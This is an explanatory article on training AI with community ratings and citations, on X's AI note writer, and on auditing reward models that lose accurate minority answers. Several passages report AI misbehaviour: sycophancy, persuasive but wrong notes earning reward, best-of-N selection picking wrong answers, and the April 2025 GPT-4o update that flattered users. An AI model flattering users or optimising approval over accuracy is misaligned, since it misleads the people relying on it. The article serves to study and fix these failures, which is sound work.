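| Blunt | 95% | 35% | 0.48 |
| Mild | 70% | 70% | 0.53 |

Both drafts pass the threshold of 0.40, so X would publish either, but the mild draft earns a higher reward. In Rafailov and colleagues' ideal solution, a model that began equally likely to write either draft would end up writing the mild one 1.6 times as often as the other if β is 0.1, and about 150 times as often if β is 0.01. A developer could reduce this effect by giving no extra reward for scores above the publication threshold.

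### The risks that Li and colleagues name

A model trained on cross-group ratings could learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, because training rewards highly rated notes even when they are inaccurate. A more capable model could find apparent evidence for almost any claim. Li and colleagues suggest having one AI system attack a note while another defends it, so that raters see its weaknesses before they judge it.

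Raters have already stopped some inaccurate AI notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes one that wrongly dated an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston to 2017, when the video was only days old. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a now-deleted post. Raters also rejected an AI note written as if Donald Trump were no longer president.

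The second risk is that a model trained to win approval from everyone will settle on a single inoffensive style. Li and colleagues therefore suggest also rewarding drafts that use a new style, framing or line of research. This would help only partly, since a model could vary its wording and sources and still leave out the disputed fact.

They also worry that AI notes could overwhelm raters and discourage people from writing their own. One remedy is to group near-identical drafts and show raters a small, varied selection. Like DGRO, this grouping could confuse a false note with its correction.

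### X's Community Writer

X has since built a system that uses community ratings at almost every stage. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, an AI note writer that X runs through the same interface it offers to outside developers. All six authors work on Community Notes, and three helped write the RLCF proposal. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using 22% of contributors' ratings.

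The system first chooses posts from four feeds. X sorts posts into these feeds by how strongly users have signalled that they are misleading, and the largest feed receives about 24,000 posts a day. The Notable Post Model then predicts which posts will receive a helpful note, using each post's text, the attention it has received and its author's history. The model is trained on earlier posts labelled by whether any note on them reached helpful status.

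Two versions of X's Grok model then research each selected post, and each version writes up to three drafts. Either can decline if the post doesn't seem misleading or good sources are unavailable. One version, CN Grok, was further trained on Community Notes data about what people found helpful. Miller and colleagues don't specify the reward used in this training, so it may differ from the RLCF proposal. A separate model picks the best draft from each version by predicting whether raters will think it addresses the claim without adding opinion.

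Several filters then reject weak drafts. One, another customised Grok model, predicts whether a note will reach helpful status. A second compares the draft with 100 recent successful notes and 100 recent failed ones, and a third checks whether the cited pages support the note's claims about an image or video.

After a note is submitted, the Deletion Model checks its ratings every minute. It predicts the note's eventual status from the number of helpful and not helpful ratings, split by the raters' viewpoints. It can delete a note after three ratings if it makes the prediction with very high confidence, and it applies a less strict standard from five ratings onwards. A note generally needs at least ten ratings to reach helpful status, so the model can delete a note well before it has enough ratings to reach that status.

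The table follows posts from the largest feed through the system over 28 days.

| Stage | Posts remaining | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the feed | 682,889 | |
| Passed the Notable Post Model | 116,649 | 17% |
| Received a draft | 76,787 | 66% |
| Received a submitted note | 8,981 | 12% |
| Received a helpful note from the Community Writer | 946 | 11% |

Most of the posts that dropped out presumably needed no note. The selection also saves contributors' time, which is scarce. Among notes that were still undecided, 54% had fewer than ten ratings. Miller and colleagues calculate that 29% of the ratings given to Community Writer notes went to notes that reached helpful status, compared with 17% for notes by the best human writers.

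### Where accurate but divisive notes could drop out

Most of these stages predict raters' approval, not accuracy, so accurate but divisive notes could disappear before many people rate them. This is an inference from the design, because Miller and colleagues don't measure how many accurate notes are lost at each stage.

The Los Angeles election rumour shows how this could happen when the system chooses posts. None of the accurate notes on those posts reached helpful status, so the Notable Post Model's training data would label the posts as not having received a helpful note. The model could then learn to skip similar rumours.

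The largest feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which people had written a helpful note, but only 55.8% remained after the Notable Post Model made its selection. The model therefore dropped about a quarter of such posts in the feed. The loss is probably larger where accurate notes are deadlocked, since the model learns to treat those posts as failures. However, X switches the model off for the smallest feed, which holds the posts with the most requests for a note, so a prominent rumour may still get through.

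At the drafting stage, extra training could favour the mild draft over the blunt one. The rejection filters could then remove any blunt draft that remained. If the Deletion Model had wrongly removed a similar note a few days earlier, that note could appear among the 100 recent failures and count against the new draft. The instructions limit this risk by allowing the filter to reject only drafts that match a specific, identifiable pattern.

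Early ratings can mislead the Deletion Model too. Suppose 90% of camp A and 40% of camp B approve of an accurate note. Its intercept would be 0.48, so it would eventually pass. But if the first three raters all come from camp B, the chance that all three reject it is:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%

Splitting the counts by viewpoint could protect this note, since the split counts would show that camp A hasn't voted yet. But they would also help the model identify and delete notes that divide the camps. A deleted note stops collecting ratings, so nobody can find out whether it would have succeeded. Dataset builders should therefore treat deleted notes as undecided.

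Small differences in pass rates compound across stages. If accurate notes pass each of four stages 80% of the time when they are uncontroversial and 60% of the time when they are divisive, about 41 out of 100 uncontroversial notes will pass all four, compared with about 13 out of 100 divisive ones.

Miller and colleagues respond to concerns about AI control by arguing that people still decide which notes X shows. People can also write a note on any post, and 30% of posts with a helpful note had no proposed AI note. Because the system rejects some drafts before raters see them, more ratings may go to contentious notes by human writers. But raters then have no say over the rejected drafts.

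### How the quota rewards agreement

X limits how many notes each AI writer can submit. The limit depends mainly on the writer's hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + undecided)

Suppose two AI writers have each submitted 100 notes, and every undecided note has at least ten ratings.

| | Helpful | Not helpful | Undecided | Hit rate | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
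| Writer 1 | 20 | 5 | 75 | 15% | 200 notes |
| Writer 2 | 5 | 5 | 90 | 0% | 5 notes |

These limits assume that each writer's other recent notes had the same mix of results. Writer 1 must also already average at least 40 notes a day to get its limit, because X caps each writer's limit at five times its recent average.

Writer 2 may be bad at writing notes, or its 90 undecided notes may be accurate corrections of political rumours on which raters are deadlocked. The formula treats both cases the same. If 30 of those notes had won enough support from raters on the other side, the hit rate would be 30% and the limit would be 500 notes a day. Because its hit rate is zero, Writer 2 also gets access only to the smallest feed.

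An operator who wants to publish more notes therefore has a reason to avoid divisive subjects, even if nobody trains the model to avoid them. A separate allowance for requested notes on contested claims could weaken that incentive, but it would also let more bad notes through.

### What outside evaluations found

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the American think tank R Street, compared 31,464 AI notes with 392,451 human notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. AI notes reached helpful status 18.0% of the time and human notes 8.9%. The difference was larger for political notes, with 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human notes reaching helpful status.

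This is evidence against the worry that AI writers will fail on divisive subjects. But not every political note divides raters, and AI writers may choose the political posts where raters agree most easily. The study also didn't check whether the notes were accurate.

Purnell describes a rule in X's code that holds back notes supported mainly by one side, even when most raters approve. Purnell classified 7,040 of the 22,499 undecided AI notes as having too few ratings, which leaves about 15,500 that the rule had blocked. Purnell concludes that well-sourced corrections about conflicts and politics are the least likely to appear, though they may be the most valuable AI notes.

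One of the study's main measures can't detect this loss because it excludes every undecided note, including those that raters liked but the rule blocked. Among notes that received a final verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were judged helpful. Purnell suggests sending raters first to notes by writers who do well on this measure. This would produce more published notes but could leave writers on contested subjects with even fewer ratings.

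Li and Bakker, who both also worked on the RLCF proposal, ran their own AI note writer on X for three months and reported the results in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). On the same posts, 13.1% of their 1,614 AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.0% of 1,332 human notes.

Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes often arrived later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

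Human notes in this experiment succeeded at about twice the average rate for human notes in Purnell's data. This suggests that AI writers work on posts where notes succeed more easily, and that some of their advantage in Purnell's comparison comes from the choice of posts.

On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The advantage also shrank towards both extremes of viewpoint. An AI note can score higher overall without winning much more support from the people who are hardest to persuade.

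Neither study measured accuracy independently. Li and Bakker found no significant difference in how often raters marked AI and human notes as incorrect. The more common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need a note, often because the AI writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The AI writer's advantage was largest on health and on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, which is encouraging for notes like the knuckle correction.

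AI writers still depend on other people's research. Their notes often cite Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes. The 29 fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) thought AI writers could support professional work but not replace it. If no established source supports an accurate claim yet, an AI writer has little to cite.

X has also tried letting contributors revise AI drafts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyses 19,146 versions of these collaborative notes. The AI system adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement. This selectivity probably keeps out a lot of opinion, but it also means a model decides which objections to act on.

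Revision raised the notes' scores, but only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. De and colleagues think a shortage of ratings is a major reason. The collaborative notes had a median of five raters, and 76.5% of the posts they covered had no other proposed note. The low success rate may therefore reflect a lack of attention to these posts as much as poor notes.

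### Who writes the notes and who may train on them

In May 2026, Indicator reported that eight AI contributors had written 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of the month, and described the people behind such accounts as hobbyists and researchers. The Community Writer paper later revealed that X itself ran most of these accounts. DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing* that X's six accounts wrote more than 90% of AI notes in September and 55% of all notes that reached helpful status.

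DiResta found that about 9% of the six accounts' notes reached helpful status, counting deleted notes. This rate was similar to those of other leading AI writers and lower than those of some of the most prolific human writers. DiResta suggests that X's advantage comes partly from access and scale, since it can use its own models and data for free. In June, the system drafted about 240,000 notes, of which about 3,600 reached helpful status.

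More than half of recent successful notes come from X's Community Writer, which X trained partly on earlier successful notes. A model trained on recent notes will therefore partly imitate the Community Writer, even if independent human raters approved every note. Purnell identified AI accounts by their enrolment status in X's public data, so a developer can separate AI notes from human ones and check the results on each group.

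Outsiders can study the stages of X's Community Writer, because X has released its code and prompts, but they can't freely repeat X's training. Miller and colleagues note that X prohibits using its developer interfaces or content to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model. A developer who wants to train a large model on the notes and ratings should first check whether the ban covers that data.

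### Citations as community feedback

Researchers have also used the name RLCF for training on scientific citations, another kind of community record. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to train a model to recognise and propose research with high potential impact. They ranked papers with significantly more citations higher, regardless of who cited them. Unlike bridging, this method doesn't require agreement between opposing groups.

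Tong and colleagues made 720,341 preference pairs from 2.1 million papers published through 2024. They matched papers by field and date, since older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. A model called Scientific Judge read the titles and abstracts of each pair, wrote out its reasoning and chose one. It received a reward of 1 if it chose the paper with more citations and 0 if it didn't.

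The table shows results for the 30-billion-parameter version. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the same paper when the researchers swapped the order.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, same period as the training data | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
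| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

On the first test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6%. Scientific Judge's gains persisted when the researchers compared papers linked to the same faculty member or papers on closely matched topics, so the gains didn't come only from favoring famous authors or fashionable subjects.

The team then used a smaller version of the judge to train Scientific Thinker, a model that proposes follow-up ideas to existing papers. For each paper, it wrote a group of ideas, and the judge compared every pair:

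reward = number of ideas beaten / (number of ideas in the group − 1)

A majority of three other language models preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas to the original model's in 81.5% of comparisons. When the team used a judge with no citation training, the figure was 73.0%, so citation training explains only part of the improvement. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the result shows only that other models preferred the ideas.

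Work that is right but initially ignored can receive the wrong label. Suppose two papers appear in 2022, and by the end of 2024 the first has 60 citations and the second has 4. The first then gains 5 a year. The second gains 2 a year until researchers confirm its result, then 40 a year from 2027. It overtakes the first in 2028, but a dataset made in 2024 still labels it the worse paper.

Tong and colleagues define impact as the total citations a paper is expected to receive over an unlimited period, so this label could be wrong by their own definition. They acknowledge that some papers are cited little at first but become influential later, and they suggest modelling how citations change over time.

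Their tests are unlikely to reveal the problem, because citations to papers from 2025, review scores and online attention all measure early reception. A model that undervalues work that is slow to gain recognition could do well on all of them. If researchers used such a model to decide which ideas to pursue, ignored work might receive even less attention, and later citation data would appear to confirm the model's ratings.

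Training only on papers at least twenty years old would correct some of these labels. It would also teach the model an earlier generation's interests, and a correct paper that nobody rediscovered would still be rated too low. A mistaken paper can also be rated too highly, because many of its citations may come from people refuting it.

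## Checking the trained model for lost minority answers

A reward model trained on a community's judgements can predict that community's votes well and still give low scores to accurate minority answers. To check for this, a developer needs questions whose right answers don't depend on votes, and needs to know which of those questions the community got wrong.

### Choosing and splitting the questions

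The audit can reuse the factual questions that specialists judged when testing whether votes follow accuracy. The developer should keep most of these threads out of the training data, or the reward model may memorize the labels.

Public tests can supply some questions. *TruthfulQA* (2021) has 817 questions in 38 categories, designed to draw out popular misconceptions. The best model in the original study, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, while people answered 94% truthfully. A particular community may therefore get a question about a famous myth right, so the developer still has to check how the community voted.

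*RewardBench 2* (2025), a set of tests for reward models, used two language models as a cheaper way to check which answers were accurate. GPT-4o sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate ones, then Claude Sonnet 3.7 picked the most accurate of four. The paper discarded the items on which the two models disagreed, around 30% of the total. This method would be risky in an audit of minority answers, because two language models may share a popular misconception and the discarded items may include the most useful questions. The paper also found that reward models had more trouble with natural mistakes than with planted errors, so the wrong answers in the audit should be real ones from the threads.

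The developer then splits the questions by whether the community scored the accurate answer higher. Questions the majority got wrong may be scarce. If specialists check 200 questions and the majority was right on 160, only 40 are left for the most important part of the audit.

### Matching the answers

If the accurate answer in a pair is short and blunt and the popular one is long and friendly, the accurate answer may score low for reasons unrelated to its content. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used 266 misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. In each test, a user stated the misconception, and the reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed and a truthful one that didn't. The agreeing answer beat a bare correction 95% of the time, but it usually lost to a correction that explained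 why the user was wrong. A developer who had tested only bare corrections would have greatly overestimated the reward model's preference for agreement over truth.

An editor can give both answers a similar length, tone and level of confidence without changing what they claim. The originals are worth scoring too. If the accurate answer loses in its original form but wins after editing, the reward model is penalising the way dissenters write, which needs a different fix.

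Dialect also affects how well reward models pick the better answer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers took 1,843 prompts from the original RewardBench, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rule-based programs to translate them from mainstream American English. They assumed that translation didn't change which answer was better, so a reward model that ignored dialect should have done equally well on both versions. All 17 did worse on the translations, by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

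In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. One reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher in the translation.

The models also scored answers in mainstream English higher than machine translations of them into African American Language. But on 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, the results were mixed, and slightly more models favoured African American Language than mainstream English. Awkward machine translation may therefore explain part of the gap. Dialect speakers had rated one of the translation programs 4.7 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3 for sounding natural.

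This audit shows that the same answer can score differently when written in another dialect. It doesn't test how accurate dissent scores, since someone who speaks African American Language may agree with the majority on every factual question. But a developer can adapt the method to test this by writing the majority answer and the dissenting one in the same dialect, scoring both, and repeating the test in another dialect.

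### Scoring the pairs

The reward model now scores both answers to each question, and the developer counts how often the accurate one comes out ahead. Suppose the 200 questions give these results:

| Community's majority | Questions | Accurate answer scored higher | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 160 | 144 | 90% |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| All questions | 200 | 154 | 77% |

The reward model is 77% accurate overall, but it does much worse than chance on the 40 questions the majority got wrong. A reward model that always scored the majority's answer higher would be 80% accurate overall, so a developer who chose between the two by overall accuracy would pick it, even though it never favours an accurate minority answer.

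With 40 questions, the margin of error on the 25% is about 13 percentage points. That is small enough to show that the true figure is below 50%, but too large to tell two similar reward models apart.

*TRUER* (2026) describes a similar masking effect in a method that rewards a language model for matching the most common of its own answers. When the most common answer was wrong, the method rewarded it but correctly gave no reward to the other wrong answers, so the overall accuracy of its rewards stayed high.

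A developer who gets a low score should repeat the test with a differently worded prompt before concluding that the votes caused it. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that a highly ranked reward model picked the morally acceptable action in only 39% of pairs on one test. Adding an explicit instruction to the prompt raised this to 99.6%.

Even if a low score persists after the questions are reworded, the votes may not have caused it. Questions that fool most voters may be hard for any model, and language models also learn popular beliefs from ordinary text. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 language models on multiple-choice questions and found that their mistakes tended towards the more popular options, as measured by Wikipedia page views.

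The developer therefore needs a second reward model, built from the same language model but trained without the community's data. If it picks the accurate answer on 60% of the 40 questions, the community's data probably caused the first model's low score. If it also scores only 25%, correcting the vote labels may not be enough.

### Repeating the test on the language model

A reward model that usually ranks two answers correctly can still train a language model to give the wrong one. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They prove that preference training makes agreement more common when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. Strong training can have this effect even if corrections score higher on average. Their mathematics also applies to other kinds of wrong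 answer.

Suppose a language model answers the knuckle question correctly half the time. The reward model gives every correct answer a score of 1. It gives 90% of the wrong answers a 0, but the other 10%, which are unusually well written, get a 3. A correct answer therefore scores higher than a wrong one in 90% of pairs.

Now suppose the language model writes several drafts and a program returns the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. With four drafts, the returned answer is wrong about 23% of the time, down from 50%. With 32 drafts, the drafts usually include at least one of the well-written wrong answers, and the returned answer is wrong 81% of the time. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, because stronger training also favours the highest scores.

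The developer tests the language model by asking it each of the 200 questions without including either answer in the prompt. The developer collects perhaps 20 replies per question from before preference training and 20 from after it. Specialists mark each reply as accurate, as the popular mistake or as something else. The last category includes replies that avoid the subject, which a model may learn to do. Repeating the questions with the user stating the popular belief would show whether a model that had answered accurately switches to the popular mistake.

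If the product searches a forum before it answers, the developer should test it with the search switched on. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* put 10,000 queries to Reddit Answers three times each. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of the comments in the retrieved threads but only 0.53% of those the system used. The researchers didn't check which comments were accurate, but a downvoted correction would rarely reach the user of such a product, however well the developer had trained the model.

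### What existing audits measured

No published audit seems to have split its questions by whether a community's voters were right. Several come close to parts of this test.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with the opinions of different groups of people. One test used 493 questions from Pew Research surveys and the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. Elle scored every answer option with each reward model and turned the scores into shares:

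share of option c = exp(r(c)) / sum of exp(r) over all options

Here r(c) is the reward model's score for option c. Alignment with a group is 1 if these shares match the group's answers exactly, and 0 if they are as far apart as possible.

The models ranked the groups in a fairly similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. They agreed most with people from the American South with less formal education. Telling a model which group to answer for did not reliably bring its answers closer to that group's.

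The level of alignment depended mainly on the model. On a second dataset, alignment with all respondents combined ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The formula may explain part of this range, because multiplying all of a model's scores by ten makes the shares far more lopsided without changing the order of the options.

Elle points out that these questions have no correct answers. Low alignment with a group means the model favours other opinions, which may be no more or less accurate. A reward model could match every group perfectly and still fail on the 40 questions if most people in every group believed the same myths.

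A developer should also break the results down by subject, because an overall figure can hide opposite biases. Ghazaryan and Dönmez evaluated 27 reward models, partly on pairs of sentences in which one fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. One model, Skywork-8B, gave the higher score to the sentence that contradicted the stereotype in 36% of the pairs about gender and 60% of those about religion, but its figure for all pairs was 49%, which looks neutral. A reward model could similarly favour accurate minority answers about programming and reject those about health.

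The Claude 2 experiment is the closest to a direct test because every question has a settled answer. Sharma and colleagues sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. At the hardest level, the reward model favoured the answer that agreed with the misconception 45% of the time, even when the alternative was a correction with an explanation. Crowd workers without internet access also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the difficulty rose, so collecting more judgements from similar people might not solve the problem.

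But a misconception that is difficult for Claude 2 isn't necessarily one that most people hold, and Anthropic trained this reward model on paid human comparisons and AI judgements. The user also stated the misconception each time, so we can't use the results to distinguish agreement with the user from agreement with popular opinion.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in the training data. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. In a check on 99 new examples, the model's judgments matched those of experts 93% of the time. The table shows how often people chose the more agreeable answer minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

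| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's paid comparisons) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. The result for invalid claims on Chatbot Arena is still a concern, and it can't be seen in the overall figure of 8.6. Like the audit, this study splits claims by validity, but it concerns agreement with one user and doesn't test a trained reward model.

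### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update had passed OpenAI's tests because none of them measured this behaviour.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift.

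OpenAI blames the ratings only in part. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In a shorter notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Most of OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

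The trial and the new reward signal both measured users' approval, so the trial was unlikely to show that approval was a poor guide. A developer who trains a model on a forum's votes and then tests it against the same forum's votes has the same problem.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and promised to take testers' impressions more seriously.

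The case is good evidence that a reward signal based on approval can contribute to harmful behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the loss of accurate minority answers, because the ratings came from individuals judging their own conversations and OpenAI published no figures on how the update affected accuracy.

### Repairs that keep disagreement in the data

If an audit finds that accurate minority answers are losing, the developer can change what the reward model learns from. The simplest change is to train on the vote split instead of the winner. If 70% of voters prefer the knuckle warning, the penalty for that pair becomes:

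penalty = −0.7 × ln P(warning preferred) − 0.3 × ln P(correction preferred)

The score gap then settles at the level that matches the split, unlike in the 55/45 example with winner-only labels.

Choosing one winner can discard a lot of information. For *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Malaysia judged answers to 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted more than one answer. To keep the split, the developer needs separate counts for each side, which many forums don't publish. Even then, the correction scores lower than the warning, and the final stage of training can exaggerate the difference.

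Keeping each group's labels separate preserves more detail. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites evidence that models mispredict minority annotators' preferences even when they predict the majority's well. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that averaging disadvantages minority groups from the start and that fixes after release treat only the symptoms.

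To separate the labels by group, a developer has to know who voted, which raises privacy problems. Small groups also supply few labels. The developer must then decide how to combine the groups' scores when the user's group is unknown or irrelevant. Bridging is one way to do this, but a doctor's answer would still score low if most voters in every group rejected it.

Another approach is to model the spread of preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses distributional preference learning, in which a reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Two answers might both average 5 out of 10, one because everybody gives it a 5 and the other because half the voters give it a 1 and half a 9. A developer could send answers with a wide spread to specialists. But the spread doesn't show whether people disagree because of expertise,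 taste or carelessness, and a minority too small to widen it would go unnoticed.

MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, fits separate reward models for groups with different preferences, then trains the language model to raise the average score of whichever group scores lowest.

Suppose 70% of people want the knuckle warning and 30% want the correction, and each group's score is 1 when the model gives the answer it wants and 0 otherwise. Ignoring the penalty for drifting from the starting point, training on the average would make the model always give the warning, for an average score of 0.7. MaxMin would make it give each answer half the time, so both groups would average 0.5. The overall average would therefore fall from 0.7 to 0.5, and the model would still repeat the myth in half its replies.

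A site can also collect better votes. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, gives readers two votes on a comment, one for its overall value and one for whether they agree with it. A reader can upvote a careful correction while disagreeing with its conclusion. A developer could build preference pairs from the value votes and use the agreement votes to find disputed answers.

Two-axis voting can't separate the motives behind votes that people have already cast elsewhere. Readers may still rate comments they dislike as low in value, and a thoughtful comment can be wrong.

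None of these methods helps if the accurate answer isn't among the candidates. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by comparing the survey choices of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India with the output of 21 language models. People's values varied widely within each country, but the models' English answers fell in a narrow range that matched only 41% of people's preferences.

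Annotators therefore often could not choose an answer that reflected their values. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. When they asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

Models also learned more from the varied answers. The researchers fine-tuned models towards particular values. Models trained on ordinary answers beat the originals little more than half the time, while those trained on varied answers beat them about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers for training and judged the results, so these figures measure how well the models learned GPT-4o's idea of each value.

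Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how opinion divides on those prompts. Annotators also explained their choices in 44% of comparisons, which could help separate factual objections from matters of taste.

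The main cost is labour, at $28 to $90 an hour. The dataset is also about values, and candidate answers that reflect different values may all be inaccurate. For factual questions, a developer could ask for answers that make different claims.

### When the minority is wrong

A method that protects every minority view will also protect false ones. In the MaxMin example, the result doesn't depend on group size, so if 1% of people believed that a vaccine contained microchips and wanted the model to say so, it would do so half the time.

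The audit can reveal this problem because it includes the 160 questions on which the minority was wrong. Suppose a repair raises accuracy on the other 40 questions from 25% to 75%, but lowers it on the 160 from 90% to 70%. The reward model gains 20 correct answers and loses 32, so overall accuracy falls from 77% to 71%. A developer who tested only the 40 questions would think the repair had worked.

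An accuracy check limits the damage because it protects accurate answers, whether or not they are popular. The developer changes a label only when specialists find that the minority's answer is accurate and the majority's isn't. This would protect the knuckle correction but not the vaccine claim.

Specialists make mistakes too. If they judge 95% of the 200 pairs correctly, they will fix 38 of the 40 wrong labels but reverse 8 of the 160 right ones. The share of correct labels rises from 80% to 95%, but 8 of the 46 reversals favor a wrong minority answer. A second specialist reviewing only the reversals would catch many of these errors with little extra work.

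Reviewing every pair in a large dataset would cost too much, so the developer has to choose which ones to review. Good candidates include pairs with a close vote, pairs on subjects where the audit found failures, and pairs on questions where a fresh panel's surprisingly popular answer differs from the majority's. The developer also needs a random sample of pairs with one-sided votes, because some accurate answers have almost no supporters.

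Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward itself by subtracting a penalty when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop such answers from becoming more common than they were before preference training. A developer could do the same for popular mistakes that specialists have identified. This would stop training from making those mistakes more common, but it wouldn't remove the ones the language model already made.

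Specialists cannot settle some disputes. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should still put an objective minimum standard first, and accepts that this rules out many genuine preferences. Accuracy is a reasonable minimum for questions of fact, but for questions of taste or values, it is safer to keep the split in the votes than to ask specialists to choose a winner.
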